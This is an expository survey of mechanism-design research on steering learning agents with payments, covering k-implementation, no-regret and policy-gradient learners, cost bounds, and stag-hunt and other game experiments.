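A designer who would accept any of several outcomes can sometimes pay much less than one who wants a specific outcome. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or quit. If neither quits, one wins 2 when the coins match and the other wins 2 when they differ, and the loser gets 0. If both quit, each gets 3. If only one quits, both get 0. Making them settle on any particular pair of coins costs 2, because the loser would gain 2 by switching. But if the designer only wants to stop them quitting, it can promise each player slightly more than 3 for choosing heads when the other quits. Heads then dominates quitting, so nobody quits and the designer pays nothing. Eidenbenz and colleagues give an example in which a set of four outcomes costs 2, although each of the four would cost 11 by itself.

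Finding the cheapest schedule for a set is difficult, and it took nearly two decades to establish how difficult. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have none known. They thought an "exact" version, in which all the desired actions must remain undominated to leave the agents as much freedom as possible, was easier, and they gave a fast algorithm for it. Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both results. The hardness proof translates logical formulas into games and relies on a payment of 2 being enough only when the formula has a solution, but 2 can also be enough when it has none. The algorithm for the exact version can overpay, and in one game it returns a cost of 5 where 3 is enough.

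Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, gave correct hardness proofs for games with six players, and for two players if a random mixture of actions may count as dominating another action. Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023), in *Game Implementation*, then proved that the problem is NP-hard for two players and ordinary actions, even with a budget of zero. The exact version is also NP-hard for two players. Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the slower algorithm that Eidenbenz and colleagues had proposed for the exact version, and repaired it for a large class of games. It remains open whether the problem is NP-complete, which would also require that a proposed solution is always quick to check. Deng and colleagues say it is, but Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in the full version of *Game Implementation*, claim only NP-hardness because promises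 can be arbitrary real numbers, which might take too long to write down.

The main difficulty is deciding which desired action should dominate each undesired one. A promise is free only if the agents never reach the outcome it is attached to, and that depends on which actions the other promises eliminate. Chen and colleagues define a promise-Nash equilibrium as a set of actions for each agent such that, for every action outside its set, the agent has one inside that does at least as well whenever the other agents stay within their sets. Heads and tails form such a set in the game above. Checking a given set is quick, but searching for one among all the outcomes the designer would accept can take too long.

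These are worst-case results, and typical games may be easier. Deng and colleagues also studied a related problem that limits each agent's payment separately, and wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, which optimisation software can handle. On 500 random two-player games with ten actions each, its solutions cost on average less than 1% more than the best ones found by exhaustive search. Exhaustive search took 580 seconds on average with nine actions per player, while the mixed-integer program took 216 seconds with 70 actions. A designer with a single target outcome needs only the cost formula.

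### How this differs from classical mechanism design

In classical mechanism design, the designer sets the rules of the game. A government that auctions radio licences decides what counts as a bid, who wins and what each bidder pays. In k-implementation, the designer faces a game whose rules are already fixed. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the examples of a network manager who cannot replace the communication protocols everyone already uses and a broker who cannot change an auction house's rules.

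The classical designer may also charge the agents, which changes the cost formula. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 2.1 for defecting lowers the payoff for defecting from 5 to 2.9 against a cooperator and from 1 to −1.1 against a defector. Cooperating earns 3 and 0 respectively, so it is dominant. Both players cooperate and nobody pays the fine, so the designer gets cooperation for free, whereas promises alone cost 4 per round. Deng and colleagues remark in a footnote that unlimited negative payments always solve the problem. Ruling out negative payments resembles limited liability in contract theory, which sets a minimum on what an agent can be paid. This restriction raises the formula's cost only for targets that are not equilibria, because promises alone implement a pure equilibrium for free.

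## Steering agents whose regret vanishes

Promising each agent a payment of 3 if it hunts alone makes hunting dominant in the stag hunt. Learning agents still take time to stop gathering, and how long depends on how they learn. Zhang and colleagues assume only that every agent's regret vanishes. They ask when non-negative payments can steer such agents to a chosen equilibrium and keep them there while the average payment goes to zero.

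### The steering problem

The designer knows the game, which has n agents and rewards between 0 and 1, and picks a pure Nash equilibrium d as the target. In each of T rounds, the designer sets a payment function uᵢ for each agent i, with values between 0 and the per-round cap P, and the agent earns its own reward rᵢ plus the payment. The designer knows nothing about how the agents choose except a bound R(T) on their regret, and this bound grows more slowly than T. Payments increase the width of the reward range from 1 to P + 1, so R(T) bounds the regret divided by P + 1.

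Steering succeeds if the average realised payment to each agent and the directness gap both go to zero as T grows. The directness gap depends only on outcomes, so the agents may plan to do anything in situations that never arise under the target.

The total payment, however, has to keep growing. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a coordination game, and their argument carries over to the stag hunt. Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 5 makes a joint hunt pay 1, gathering pay 0.8 beside a hunter and 0.4 beside a gatherer, and hunting alone pay 0. The argument uses two agents who gather whenever (G, G) is an equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. (G, G) stops being an equilibrium only if the designer promises one of them more than 0.4 for hunting alone. In such a round, the agents play that outcome and collect the payment. A designer with a total budget B can afford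 this fewer than 2.5B times, and the agents gather in all other rounds. They incur regret only in the rounds where they collect such a payment. If they first spend B² rounds playing any equilibrium of the game with payments, that regret stays within a limit of order √T that does not depend on B.

The designer could move the coin-tossers past the threshold for about 110 and then stop paying because those agents followed natural policy gradient, so their response to a bonus was known. The no-regret property also allows agents who take the money each time and go straight back to gathering.

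### The rule for one-shot games

For one-shot games, Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus α to the promises of k-implementation:

| Agent i | Everyone else follows the target | Someone else deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **follows the target** | α | 1 + α |
| **deviates** | 0 | 0 |

Following the target then beats every other action by at least α. If everyone else follows, the agent could not gain by deviating even without the bonus, because the target is an equilibrium. If someone else deviates, the compensation of 1 is at least as large as anything the agent could gain by deviating too, since its own rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without the bonus, an agent who earns exactly as much from another action could keep playing that action forever with no regret.

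The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let δᵢ be the average probability, over all rounds, that agent i deviates.

1. Each deviation costs the agent at least α compared with always following the target, so its regret is at least αTδᵢ.
2. The largest payment is 1 + α, which is at most 2. The agent's regret is therefore at most 3R(T), and certainly at most 4R(T). Writing ε = 4nR(T)/T, this gives δᵢ ≤ ε/(nα).
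3. Adding up over the n agents, somebody deviates in at most a share ε/α of the rounds.
4. Each such round takes weight from the target outcome and puts the same weight on another outcome, so the directness gap is at most 2ε/α.
5. An agent receives at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds where somebody else deviates. Its average payment is at most α + ε/α.

A larger bonus makes deviations rarer but increases the payment in every round. Setting α = √ε balances these effects and keeps both the directness gap and the average payment at or below 2√ε.

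For a sense of scale, take two agents with R(T) = √T. This is a realistic figure: Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give a regret bound of √(T log m) for multiplicative weights with m actions, which is about 0.83√T for two actions. Then ε = 8/√T, and the guarantee becomes:

| Rounds T | Bonus α | Bound on gap and on average payment | Bound on total payment per agent |
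|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.28 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 10⁶ | 0.089 | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, because it shrinks with the fourth root of T.

The slow rate comes from allowing for ties. In the rescaled stag hunt, a hunter beside another hunter earns 1 and would earn only 0.8 by gathering, so there is no tie and the designer can leave out the bonus. With the compensation of 1 alone, hunting is better by at least 0.2 whatever the partner does. By the same steps as before, each agent gathers in at most a fraction 10/√T of the rounds. After a million rounds, the average payment is at most 0.01 and the directness gap at most 0.04, compared with 0.18 for both under the general rule. A designer who knows that the target is a strict equilibrium, and by what margin, can therefore guarantee a much lower average payment than the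 theorem does.

### Games with several moves

Zhang and colleagues also treat extensive-form games, which are trees of moves. Agents act one after another, random events can intervene, and an agent may not know where in the tree it is. A Markov game with a fixed horizon can be written as such a tree if simultaneous moves are put in sequence and kept hidden until all agents have moved. The tree grows quickly with the horizon. The two-day stag hunt has four combinations of actions each day, so it has 16 possible endings, and a ten-day version has over a million.

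The rule for one-shot games does not transfer directly to game trees, where its counterpart would be a payment for playing the whole target strategy exactly. Learning algorithms for game trees describe a strategy by listing, for each ending, the probability that the agent makes all of its own moves needed to reach it. These algorithms need rewards that are linear in those probabilities, and the probability of playing one complete strategy is not linear in them.

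Suppose first that the designer has full feedback, which means that it sees every agent's whole strategy after each round, including what the agent would have done in places that play never reached. If x is the strategies that the agents chose, x₋ᵢ those of everyone but agent i, and d₋ᵢ the others' target strategies, the designer pays agent i

uᵢ = α dᵢ·xᵢ + [rᵢ(xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] − min over x′ᵢ of [rᵢ(x′ᵢ, d₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ)]

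The first term is again a bonus for following the target. The product dᵢ·xᵢ is the sum of the agent's probabilities for all endings that its target strategy allows, so it is largest when the agent follows that strategy. It can be as large as the number of endings, |Z|, so α must be at most 1/|Z|.

The second term offsets the effect of the others' deviations from the target on the agent's reward. Adding it to the agent's own reward rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) cancels that reward and leaves rᵢ(xᵢ, d₋ᵢ), which is what the agent would have earned if everyone else had followed the target. Zhang and colleagues call this sandboxing. Since the target is an equilibrium, following it is a best reply to the others' target strategies, and the bonus makes it the only best reply.

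Sandboxing alone would sometimes fine an agent, because an agent can profit from another's deviation. Suppose the designer wants both stag hunters to gather, and one of them hunts. In the rescaled game, the other agent earns 0.8 by gathering instead of the 0.4 it would get beside a gatherer, so the second term is −0.4. If it hunts as well, it earns 1 instead of 0, and the term is −1. The third term subtracts the lower of these numbers, −1, from both, so the payments become 0.6 for gathering and 0 for hunting. The agent's preference between the two actions stays the same, because the third term does not depend on its own action.

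The complete payment lies between 0 and 3, so a constant cap suffices. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment and the directness gap are at most 3|Z|√ε, again with α = √ε. For large trees, this bound is weak at any practical number of rounds. With two agents, R(T) = √T and the 16 endings of the two-day stag hunt, α falls to 1/16 only after about 4.2 million rounds. The bound is then 3, which is still above the directness gap's maximum possible value of 2. Reducing the bound to 0.3 takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to improve the factors that depend on the game.

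### When the designer sees only the moves made

Often the designer has only trajectory feedback. It sees the path that play took through the tree and can attach a payment to each ending, but it does not learn what the agents would have done elsewhere. (The agents themselves may see more or less than this.)

Payments attached to endings then cannot reproduce the third term of the full-feedback rule, because their expected value is linear in each agent's strategy and the third term, the smallest loss over the agent's own actions, is not. Suppose an agent's partner can leave the target by going left or right. If the partner goes left, the agent loses 1 by playing a and nothing by playing b. If the partner goes right, the losses are reversed. The third term is therefore 0 whenever the partner's choice is certain. But if the partner tosses a coin, both a and b lose ½ on average, so the term is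 ½. A payment that matched the term in the two certain cases would have an expected value of 0 against the coin toss, the average of its values in those cases.

In a one-shot game, the designer can work out the minimum separately for each observed outcome, because the outcome shows everyone's complete strategy. In a game tree, an ending shows only part of each strategy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule with a constant cap steers agents in every game. Their proof uses a stag hunt with many agents, in which each agent moves at most once and either hunts or gathers.

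- A random draw picks one of the n agents or the whole group, each with probability 1/(n + 1).
- If the draw picks a single agent, only that agent acts. It earns ½ for gathering and 0 for hunting, and everyone else earns 0.
- If the draw picks the group, a second draw decides who starts, and the agents then act in turn. The first one to gather ends the round, and everyone earns 0. If all of them hunt, everyone earns 1.
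- An agent who has to act does not know which of these situations it is in.

Each agent earns 1/(n + 1) on average if all hunt, and half as much if all gather. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the designer wants all agents to hunt.

Suppose everyone gathers. An agent who switches to hunting loses ½ whenever the draw picks it alone, an expected loss of ½/(n + 1). The designer can make up for this loss in only two situations. It could pay the agent for hunting when the draw picks it alone. But the agent also hunts then in the good equilibrium, so the designer would have to keep paying forever. Or it could pay an agent who starts a group hunt and hunts, when the next agent gathers. This never happens in the good equilibrium, so the designer would pay nothing once the agents got there. But while everyone else gathers, the agent gets to hunt in a group only if it starts, which has probability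 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment would have to exceed n/2 to cover the loss.

For any cap P, one can choose a game with n at least 4P. With a cap of 2 and eight agents, for example, the free promise would have to exceed 4, so at the cap it covers only half of the loss. The rest has to come from payments that continue at the good equilibrium. Now take agents who gather whenever "everyone gathers" is an equilibrium of the game with payments, and otherwise play any equilibrium of that game. They have no regret at all. Yet in every round, the shortfall in total reward plus the designer's expected payments is at least 1/(8(n + 1)), or about 0.014 with eight agents, so the two cannot both vanish. (The printed proof has 4 in place of 8 because of a slip in subtraction, which does not affect the conclusion.)

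With full feedback, this game is no obstacle. When the draw picks only one agent, the designer could look at what the others would have done and pay that agent for hunting only if they would have gathered. Those payments would stop once everyone hunts. With trajectory feedback, the designer cannot tell the two equilibria apart when a lone agent hunts.

The theorem rules out a single cap that works for all games, but it does not show that any particular game needs a cap that grows with T. Zhang and colleagues show that a growing cap is enough for every game. Under their rule, the designer pays each agent α if everyone followed the target. If anyone deviated, it pays P to each agent who followed the target and nothing to the others.

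This rule does not make the target dominant, because each agent may want to follow it only once the others do. To avoid a circular argument, the proof starts from rounds in which two agents deviate. Once the first has deviated, the second could collect P by following the target, so when P is large, agents with little regret rarely both deviate in the same round. An agent who deviates therefore nearly always faces others who follow the target. It then gains nothing by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium, and it loses the bonus α. This argument requires α to be larger than 4|Z|/P. Since α must also go to zero for the average payment to vanish, P has to grow.

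With R(T) = √T, the cap grows as T^(1/8). The average payment is at most 8√|Z| / T^(1/8), and the directness gap is at most 2/T^(1/4). Halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. For the two-day stag hunt, the theorem begins to apply after about 4.3 billion rounds. At that point the cap is 128 and the bound on the average payment is 2, twice the largest reward in the game.

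Caps of this size would also tempt agents to collude, since one agent's deviation earns every other agent P. The no-regret assumption rules this out in the stag hunt. If two hunters took turns gathering so that the other could collect P, each hunter's regret would grow in proportion to T, because it would have done better by hunting throughout, given its partner's actions. But agents that make agreements need not satisfy the assumption.

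### Mixed targets and advice

All these rules require a pure target. A mixed equilibrium is harder to maintain because agents who randomise are indifferent between their actions, and a bonus for one action removes that indifference.

Zhang and colleagues describe a game in which payments alone cannot work. Two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. A third agent makes no choice and loses 10 whenever the other two match. The three payoffs sum to −8 after a match and −2 after a mismatch, but a mismatch is not an equilibrium, since either of the first two agents would gain 2 by switching. In the best equilibrium, both choose by tossing a coin, which gives an average total of −5.

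Suppose the two agents play a pure equilibrium of the game with payments whenever one exists, and a mixed equilibrium otherwise, so they have no regret. If they match, the total is −8. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the designer has to pay each agent at least 2. It could instead promise payments that leave no pure equilibrium, but then it would owe one of the agents more than 2 at every mismatch. The designer therefore cannot achieve the coin-toss outcome with vanishing payments.

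The designer can solve this problem by giving each agent a private recommendation, as in k-implementation. The designer tosses a separate coin for each of the two agents, so neither learns anything about the other's recommendation or gains by disobeying. Following the recommendations is a pure strategy in the larger game that includes them, so the designer can use the earlier rules to steer agents towards it. The designer now gives the bonus α for obedience and compensates agents for others' disobedience.

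The designer can reach any Bayes-correlated equilibrium this way. In such an equilibrium, a designer who can see everything that happens in the game gives recommendations by a rule that no agent gains by departing from alone. Mixed Nash equilibria and most other standard kinds of equilibrium are special cases. The convergence rates depend on T in the same way as before, but the tree becomes larger. Zhang and colleagues have the designer stop giving advice once two agents have disobeyed, which limits the number of endings to at most the cube of the original. For the two-day stag hunt, the limit is 4,096 endings.

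### Finding the target while steering

A designer may know what it values, such as the agents' total reward, without knowing which equilibrium is best. It can compute the best one first and then steer towards it, but in a large game that computation is expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the designer learn as well. It runs a no-regret algorithm of its own over recommendation rules, and scores each rule by

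(designer's objective if everyone obeys) / λ − (what the agents would gain by the deviations they chose)

The first part favours rules with good outcomes, and the second favours rules that agents have no reason to disobey. λ sets how much weight obedience gets. It has to grow over time because the designer does not know how much weight is enough, which depends on the game. With full feedback and a constant cap, the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all go to zero as T^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

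In one-shot games this also works when the designer sees only the actions taken. Zhang and colleagues left open whether it does in games with several moves, and Yorulmaz and Başar answered that question in November 2026. Their method reaches the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium, even when the designer does not know the agents' rewards. In such an equilibrium, an agent receives each recommendation only when it has to act, and receives no more after disobeying one.

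| Setting | Per-round cap | Average payment | Directness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, or full feedback | constant | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, trajectory feedback | grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |
| Target found during play, full feedback | constant | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |
| Target found during play, trajectory feedback (Yorulmaz and Başar) | grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |

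The result in the last row requires a stronger assumption about the agents. The designer labels each round with a context, and every agent must have vanishing regret within each context, as if it ran a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each label. The theorem does not cover agents that apply what they learned in one context to another, and Yorulmaz and Başar name a weaker assumption as a goal for later work. Their algorithm also keeps a weight for every combination of complete strategies, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game. They list Markov games among the open extensions.

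In their stag hunt experiment, the agents followed recommendations after the first few updates, and the designer spent most of the remaining time improving the recommendations. These started out close to uniformly random, so agents that began elsewhere first moved towards playing each action with equal probability. As the recommendations improved, the agents gradually moved together towards hunting the stag.

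### Experiments with a fixed cap

Zhang and colleagues tested their trajectory-feedback rule without the extreme values of α and P that the theorem prescribes. They fixed P and adjusted α during the run according to the agents' distance from the target. They computed the best equilibrium before each run. The agents learned with CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for game trees.

The four games were a three-player version of Kuhn poker, which uses a very small deck; a smuggling game in which one player can bribe an inspector; Battleship on a 2 × 2 grid; and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers on a road map. Each run began with ten rounds without payments. Zhang and colleagues compared four caps, each twice the size of the one before, for every game and several kinds of equilibrium. Larger caps brought the agents to the target faster but led to larger payments. In most cases,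 a P of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

In one experiment, agents using multiplicative weights played a small stag hunt in tree form from four starting points. Without payments, three of the four runs ended at the worse equilibrium. With payments that vanished over time, the agents reached the better one.

These results are much better than the bounds but do not contradict them. The impossibility proof relies on agents who respond to each payment in the way least helpful to the designer, in a game whose number of agents grows with the cap. The experiments used CFR+, which was not built to resist steering, in games with two or three players. They suggest that a modest fixed cap is enough for common algorithms in small games, but they provide little evidence about agents who notice the payment rule and exploit it.

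### Targets that are not equilibria

If the target is not an equilibrium, the average payment cannot vanish. Suppose agent i could gain g by deviating alone from the target, and play stays at the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In each round at the target, the agent forgoes g and receives only its payment for following the target. If that payment averages less than g, the agent's regret grows in proportion to T, which contradicts the assumption that its average regret vanishes. The minimum average cost per round is therefore the sum of the agents' deviation gains, the same amount that k-implementation gives for a single outcome. This argument requires that an agent who deviates cannot receive a negative payment. The designer in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) can change the agents' losses directly, and aims to have any chosen outcome played in almost every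 round at a total cost that grows more slowly than T.

Yorulmaz and colleagues study this case in an investment game where the designer can also influence what the agents know. Two agents each decide whether to invest. An agent who does not invest earns 0, and one who invests alone earns z > 0. If both invest, each earns z + y, where y is positive in a good state of the world and negative in a bad one. The designer wants both agents to invest in every round. Only the designer sees the state, and it sends a public signal about the state, following a policy it announced beforehand.

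If z + y is positive even in the bad state, investing is dominant and the designer need not intervene. Otherwise, signals may not be enough. Suppose both states are equally likely, z is 0.2, and y is 0.1 in the good state and −0.9 in the bad one. Joint investment then earns each agent 0.3 or −0.7, which averages −0.2. A signal can make the agents more optimistic in some rounds only by making them more pessimistic in others, and the average stays at −0.2. Every signalling policy therefore includes some signal after which an agent would rather not invest when the other does. Payments for investing alone do not help, because agents don't receive them when both invest. The designer has to pay each agent an average of at least 0.2 per round for as long as it wants both to invest.

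For a constant payment M to every investor, Yorulmaz and colleagues bound the share of rounds in which the agents miss the target. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√T and is inversely proportional to the smaller of the two states' values of M + z + y. That value must be positive, so M must exceed −(z + y) in the bad state. (The paper prints this condition without the minus sign.) In the example, the condition is M > 0.7, which is sufficient but more than necessary. The agents do not see the state, so if the signal is uninformative, any M above 0.2 makes investing better on average whatever the partner does.

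Yorulmaz and colleagues also propose a single round of persuasion before the repeated game. The designer commits to a signalling policy, and the agents work out their best joint response and start learning from it instead of from random play. In theory this speeds up convergence by a constant factor. In two experiments of 50 runs each, with payments of 0.24 and 0.60, agents who started this way approached the target faster. However, the payments were unnecessary in both experiments. With the first set of parameters, joint investment earns each agent at least 0.15 in either state without them. With the second, it earns 0.102 on average and the signal carries no information, so investing is already the better choice. The experiments therefore measure the value of a good starting point but do not test whether lasting payments are necessary.

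Whether a lasting payment is worthwhile depends on how much the designer values the target. Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalize this with a "correlated equilibrium with payments", a rule for recommendations and a schedule of payments under which no agent gains by disobeying. The designer's value is its own benefit from the outcome minus what it pays. They prove that the designer can approach the value of the best such equilibrium against any no-regret agents, with a shortfall that shrinks as T^(−1/4). They also prove that against some no-regret agents it cannot do better in the long run, even if it knows the game exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation costs 2 per player in every round, so the designer should pay for it only if it values mutual cooperation at more than 4 per round above mutual defection.

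## Steering agents that respond only to current policies and rewards

The no-regret guarantees are weak at realistic numbers of rounds because the designer must allow for agents who respond to each reward in the least helpful way. A designer who knows how the agents learn can predict a reward's effect before offering it. Huang and colleagues study steering for Markovian agents, whose next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards.

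Huang and colleagues justify this model partly by evidence that people rely on recent experience. They cite research on jurors, the judging of televised singing contests and betting on American football, and add that models based only on the latest experience fit people's behaviour well in some situations. Their other reason is that the no-regret assumption does not cover some common policy-gradient methods.

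This model requires less of the agents, but the designer must know more about how they learn. To steer no-regret learners, the designer needs only a bound on their regret. Here the designer needs the learning rule f, or at least a list of candidates that includes it. In the simplest case, the designer knows the rule exactly and sees the agents' policies after every round.

### Steering as a control problem

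Steering then becomes a control problem with known dynamics. The state is the agents' joint policy, and the designer's action is a schedule of steering rewards, with one number between 0 and U_max for each agent, step, game state and combination of actions. The learning rule then determines the next joint policy. In the two-day stag hunt, the schedule has 2·2·3·4 = 48 numbers per round.

Huang and colleagues have the designer maximise the expected value of

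β · η(π_T₊₁) − Σₜ C(πₜ, uₜ)

where η scores the agents' final policies, C is the expected steering reward paid in round t, and β sets how much the outcome matters relative to the cost. This is itself a Markov decision process, in which each step is one round of the agents' learning, so the designer can use reinforcement learning to solve it. When the designer knows f, it can choose the rewards from the current policies and the number of rounds left, without remembering how the agents got there.

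A large enough β keeps the designer from accepting a much worse outcome to save money. If some strategy achieves a steering gap of at most ε, the best strategy for the objective above has a gap of at most ε + ε′ when β is at least U_max·N·H·T/ε′. Here N is the number of agents, H is the number of steps in the game, and the numerator is the most the designer could spend. For two stag hunters, 500 rounds, a cap of 10 and an ε′ of 0.1, the condition requires β to be at least 100,000. Huang and colleagues used 25 in their stag hunt experiment, so the guarantee does not explain why that experiment worked.

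### A path to any target

This guarantee is only useful if some strategy achieves a small gap. For agents who follow natural policy gradient with exact advantages, Huang and colleagues prove that such a strategy exists by constructing one. Their designer can move the agents from any starting policies to any target policies in a chosen number of rounds, provided that both give every action a positive probability. Natural policy gradient multiplies probabilities by exponentials, so no probability ever reaches exactly zero. A designer whose ideal is a deterministic policy therefore aims for a slightly mixed policy close to it.

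In each round, the logarithm of an action's probability changes by α times its advantage, plus a term that is the same for all actions. To cover the distance from π₁ to the target π̃ in T equal steps, the designer therefore wants each action's advantage to equal, up to a constant,

ν(s, a) = log(π̃(a | s) / π₁(a | s)) / (αT)

It creates these advantages as follows, separately for each agent and each step of the game:

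1. It starts from the push ν(s, a) and subtracts A(s, a), the agent's current advantage under the game's own rewards. This cancels the agent's existing preferences.
2. In each state, it subtracts the average of the result under the agent's current policy. The expected payment is now zero in every state, but some payments are negative.
3. It finds the lowest of these payments across all states and actions, and subtracts it from all of them. The lowest payment becomes zero and the others are positive.

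Suppose the designer wants each of the two coin-tossers in the stag hunt, with α = 0.01, to hunt with probability 0.99 after 500 rounds. The push is 0.14 for hunting and −0.78 for gathering. Subtracting the agents' own advantages, −0.25 and +0.25, gives 0.39 and −1.03. After the second step, the designer's reward would be 0.71 for hunting and −0.71 for gathering. After the third, it is 1.42 for hunting and 0 for gathering.

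The designer recomputes these amounts every round. If a partner hunts with probability q, the bonus for hunting is 2.92 − 3q, which shrinks as the partner becomes more likely to hunt. From about round 390, when both agents hunt more than 97% of the time, the formula gives a negative bonus for hunting, so the designer instead adds a reward of a few hundredths for gathering. This stops the agents from reaching the target too early. A designer would have no practical reason to delay them, but the proof only has to show that a path exists.

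The third step does not affect learning, because it adds the same constant for every action in every state. The expected payment therefore stays equal across states, so an agent cannot increase it by heading for a particular state.

The expected payment is zero before the third step, so the entire expected cost comes from requiring that no payment be negative. In the example, this cost is 0.71 per agent in the first round and about 129 per agent over the whole run. It can be higher in a game with many states, because a large fine in one rarely visited state raises the payments in all the others.

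### How large the payments have to be

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues give this as a sufficient cap:

U_max ≥ 2H + (2/(αT)) · max |log(π̃/π₁) − E[log(π̃/π₁)]|

The maximum is over agents, steps, states and actions, and E is the average under the agent's starting policy. The first term accounts for cancelling the agents' own advantages, which lie between −H and H. The second accounts for the push, which must be stronger when the agents learn slowly or have little time. Both terms contain a factor of 2 because subtracting the lowest payment can double the highest.

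For example, suppose an agent in a one-step game with two actions has to raise its probability of choosing the first action from 1/3 to 0.99, again with α = 0.01. The logarithms of the ratios of target to starting probabilities are 1.09 and −4.20, and their average under the starting policy is −2.44. The largest distance from that average is 3.53. The cap is therefore 2 + 0.4·3.53, or about 3.4, for T = 500 and about 16 for T = 50.

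With two actions, the construction's payment never exceeds 5.29/(αT) + 1, because the log-odds of the first action must rise by 5.29 in total and the agent's own payoffs can favour the second action by at most 1.

| Rounds T | Sufficient cap | Largest payment the construction could make |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Steering the agents in fewer rounds raises the cap much more than steering them more precisely does. For 500 rounds, raising the target from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the cap only from 3.4 to 4.0.

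The same construction works for policy mirror descent, a wider family of rules. One of these, projected gradient ascent, adds the scaled advantages directly to the probabilities. The push then depends on differences between the probabilities instead of between their logarithms, and the cap for 500 rounds falls to about 2.4. These agents can also reach a deterministic policy exactly.

### Learners with noisy estimates

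The push ν is fixed in advance, so errors in the assumed learning rule affect where the agents end up. If the coin-tossers' learning rate were 0.007 instead of 0.01, they would finish at a hunting probability of 0.96 instead of 0.99. Real learners also have to estimate their advantages from experience, which makes their updates noisy.

Huang and colleagues allow for errors in the agents' advantage estimates with two numbers. λ_min measures how far the estimates point in the right direction on average, and λ_max limits their size relative to the true advantages. Exact learners have λ_min = λ_max = 1. The designer now recalculates the push each round in proportion to the remaining distance, measured in log probabilities. The expected squared distance shrinks to 1 − (λ_min/λ_max)² of its previous value each round.

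The cap, however, becomes

U_max = 2H + (2λ_min/(αλ_max²)) · (1 + λ_min/λ_max)ᵀ · D

where D is the initial distance. The exponential allows for extreme bad luck. If the noise sent the agents the wrong way in every round, the distance could grow by a factor of 1 + λ_min/λ_max each time, and the push would grow with it.

Suppose λ_min is 0.5 and λ_max is 1 in the example of an agent who moves from 1/3 to 0.99. The expected distance to the target falls below 0.01 after about 42 rounds. The first payment is roughly 264, because this version of the construction is meant to cover half the remaining distance in one round. The worst-case cap is about 10 billion. Huang and colleagues point out that, with high probability, the agents approach the target and the designer never needs payments close to the cap. The theorem therefore establishes that noisy learners can be steered in principle, but its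 cap is not useful for setting a budget.

### Experiments with a known rule

The construction ignores cost, so a practical designer has to look for cheaper payments. In some simple settings, control theory gives a formula for them. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) derives time-varying incentives for populations whose learning dynamics are known. The optimal incentive cancels the population's natural drift and adds an equal drift in the opposite direction. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains an agent 1 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector, the incentive falls as cooperation spreads, but it rises if the gain is larger against cooperators. In a simulation, the optimal incentive used less cumulative "incentive energy", the paper's measure of cost, than a constant incentive.

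Huang and colleagues instead train a small neural network to choose the payments. In their stag hunt experiment, two agents followed exact natural policy gradient with α = 0.01 for 500 rounds. The network received the log-odds of each agent's policy and the time left, and it set a reward between 0 and 10 for each agent's two actions. They trained it on random starting policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. Without steering, many starting policies led to (G, G), while the trained network steered the agents to (H, H). A larger β generally produced a smaller gap and a higher cost.

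The cap of 10 was generous. Even if both agents start out hunting only 5% of the time, the construction from the proof brings them to 99% with rewards no larger than about 3.4. For training, Huang and colleagues counted the agents' total payoff in every round, because a score given only after 500 rounds is a very sparse signal. This objective favors getting the agents to hunt the stag early, so the resulting rewards may total more than is needed to get them there by the end.

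They ran a similar experiment with matching pennies, in which one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Agents that follow natural policy gradient circle around this equilibrium, and the trained network steered them to it. Zhang and colleagues need private recommendations to reach a mixed equilibrium, because their agents may jump to a pure equilibrium whenever the payments create one. Natural policy gradient learners move gradually, so a designer who sees their exact probabilities can correct their course with payments alone.

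#### Steering from observed behaviour

Designers will rarely see the agents' exact action probabilities. Agents may keep their policies private, and the policy of a large neural network is too complex to use as an input. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a designer who sees only their actions.

Two agents moved around a three-by-three grid with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite corner. Each agent started two moves from both. The agents received 0.25 each for reaching the stag together and 0.1 each for reaching the hares together. An agent that reached the hares alone received 0.2, and one that reached the stag alone received nothing. After any arrival, both agents returned to their starting squares. An episode lasted 16 moves, so the pair could receive a total of 4 by reaching the stag together eight times, or 1.6 by reaching the hares together eight times.

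The agents were neural networks with thousands of parameters, which saw the grid as an image and learned by PPO. In each round of steering, the designer's network received 256 recent episodes and set eight rewards, four for each agent: for reaching the stag together, the hares together, the stag alone and the hares alone. The designer gave no reward for the moves in between. Agents settled on the hares without steering but learned to hunt the stag when steered, on average over five separately trained designers.

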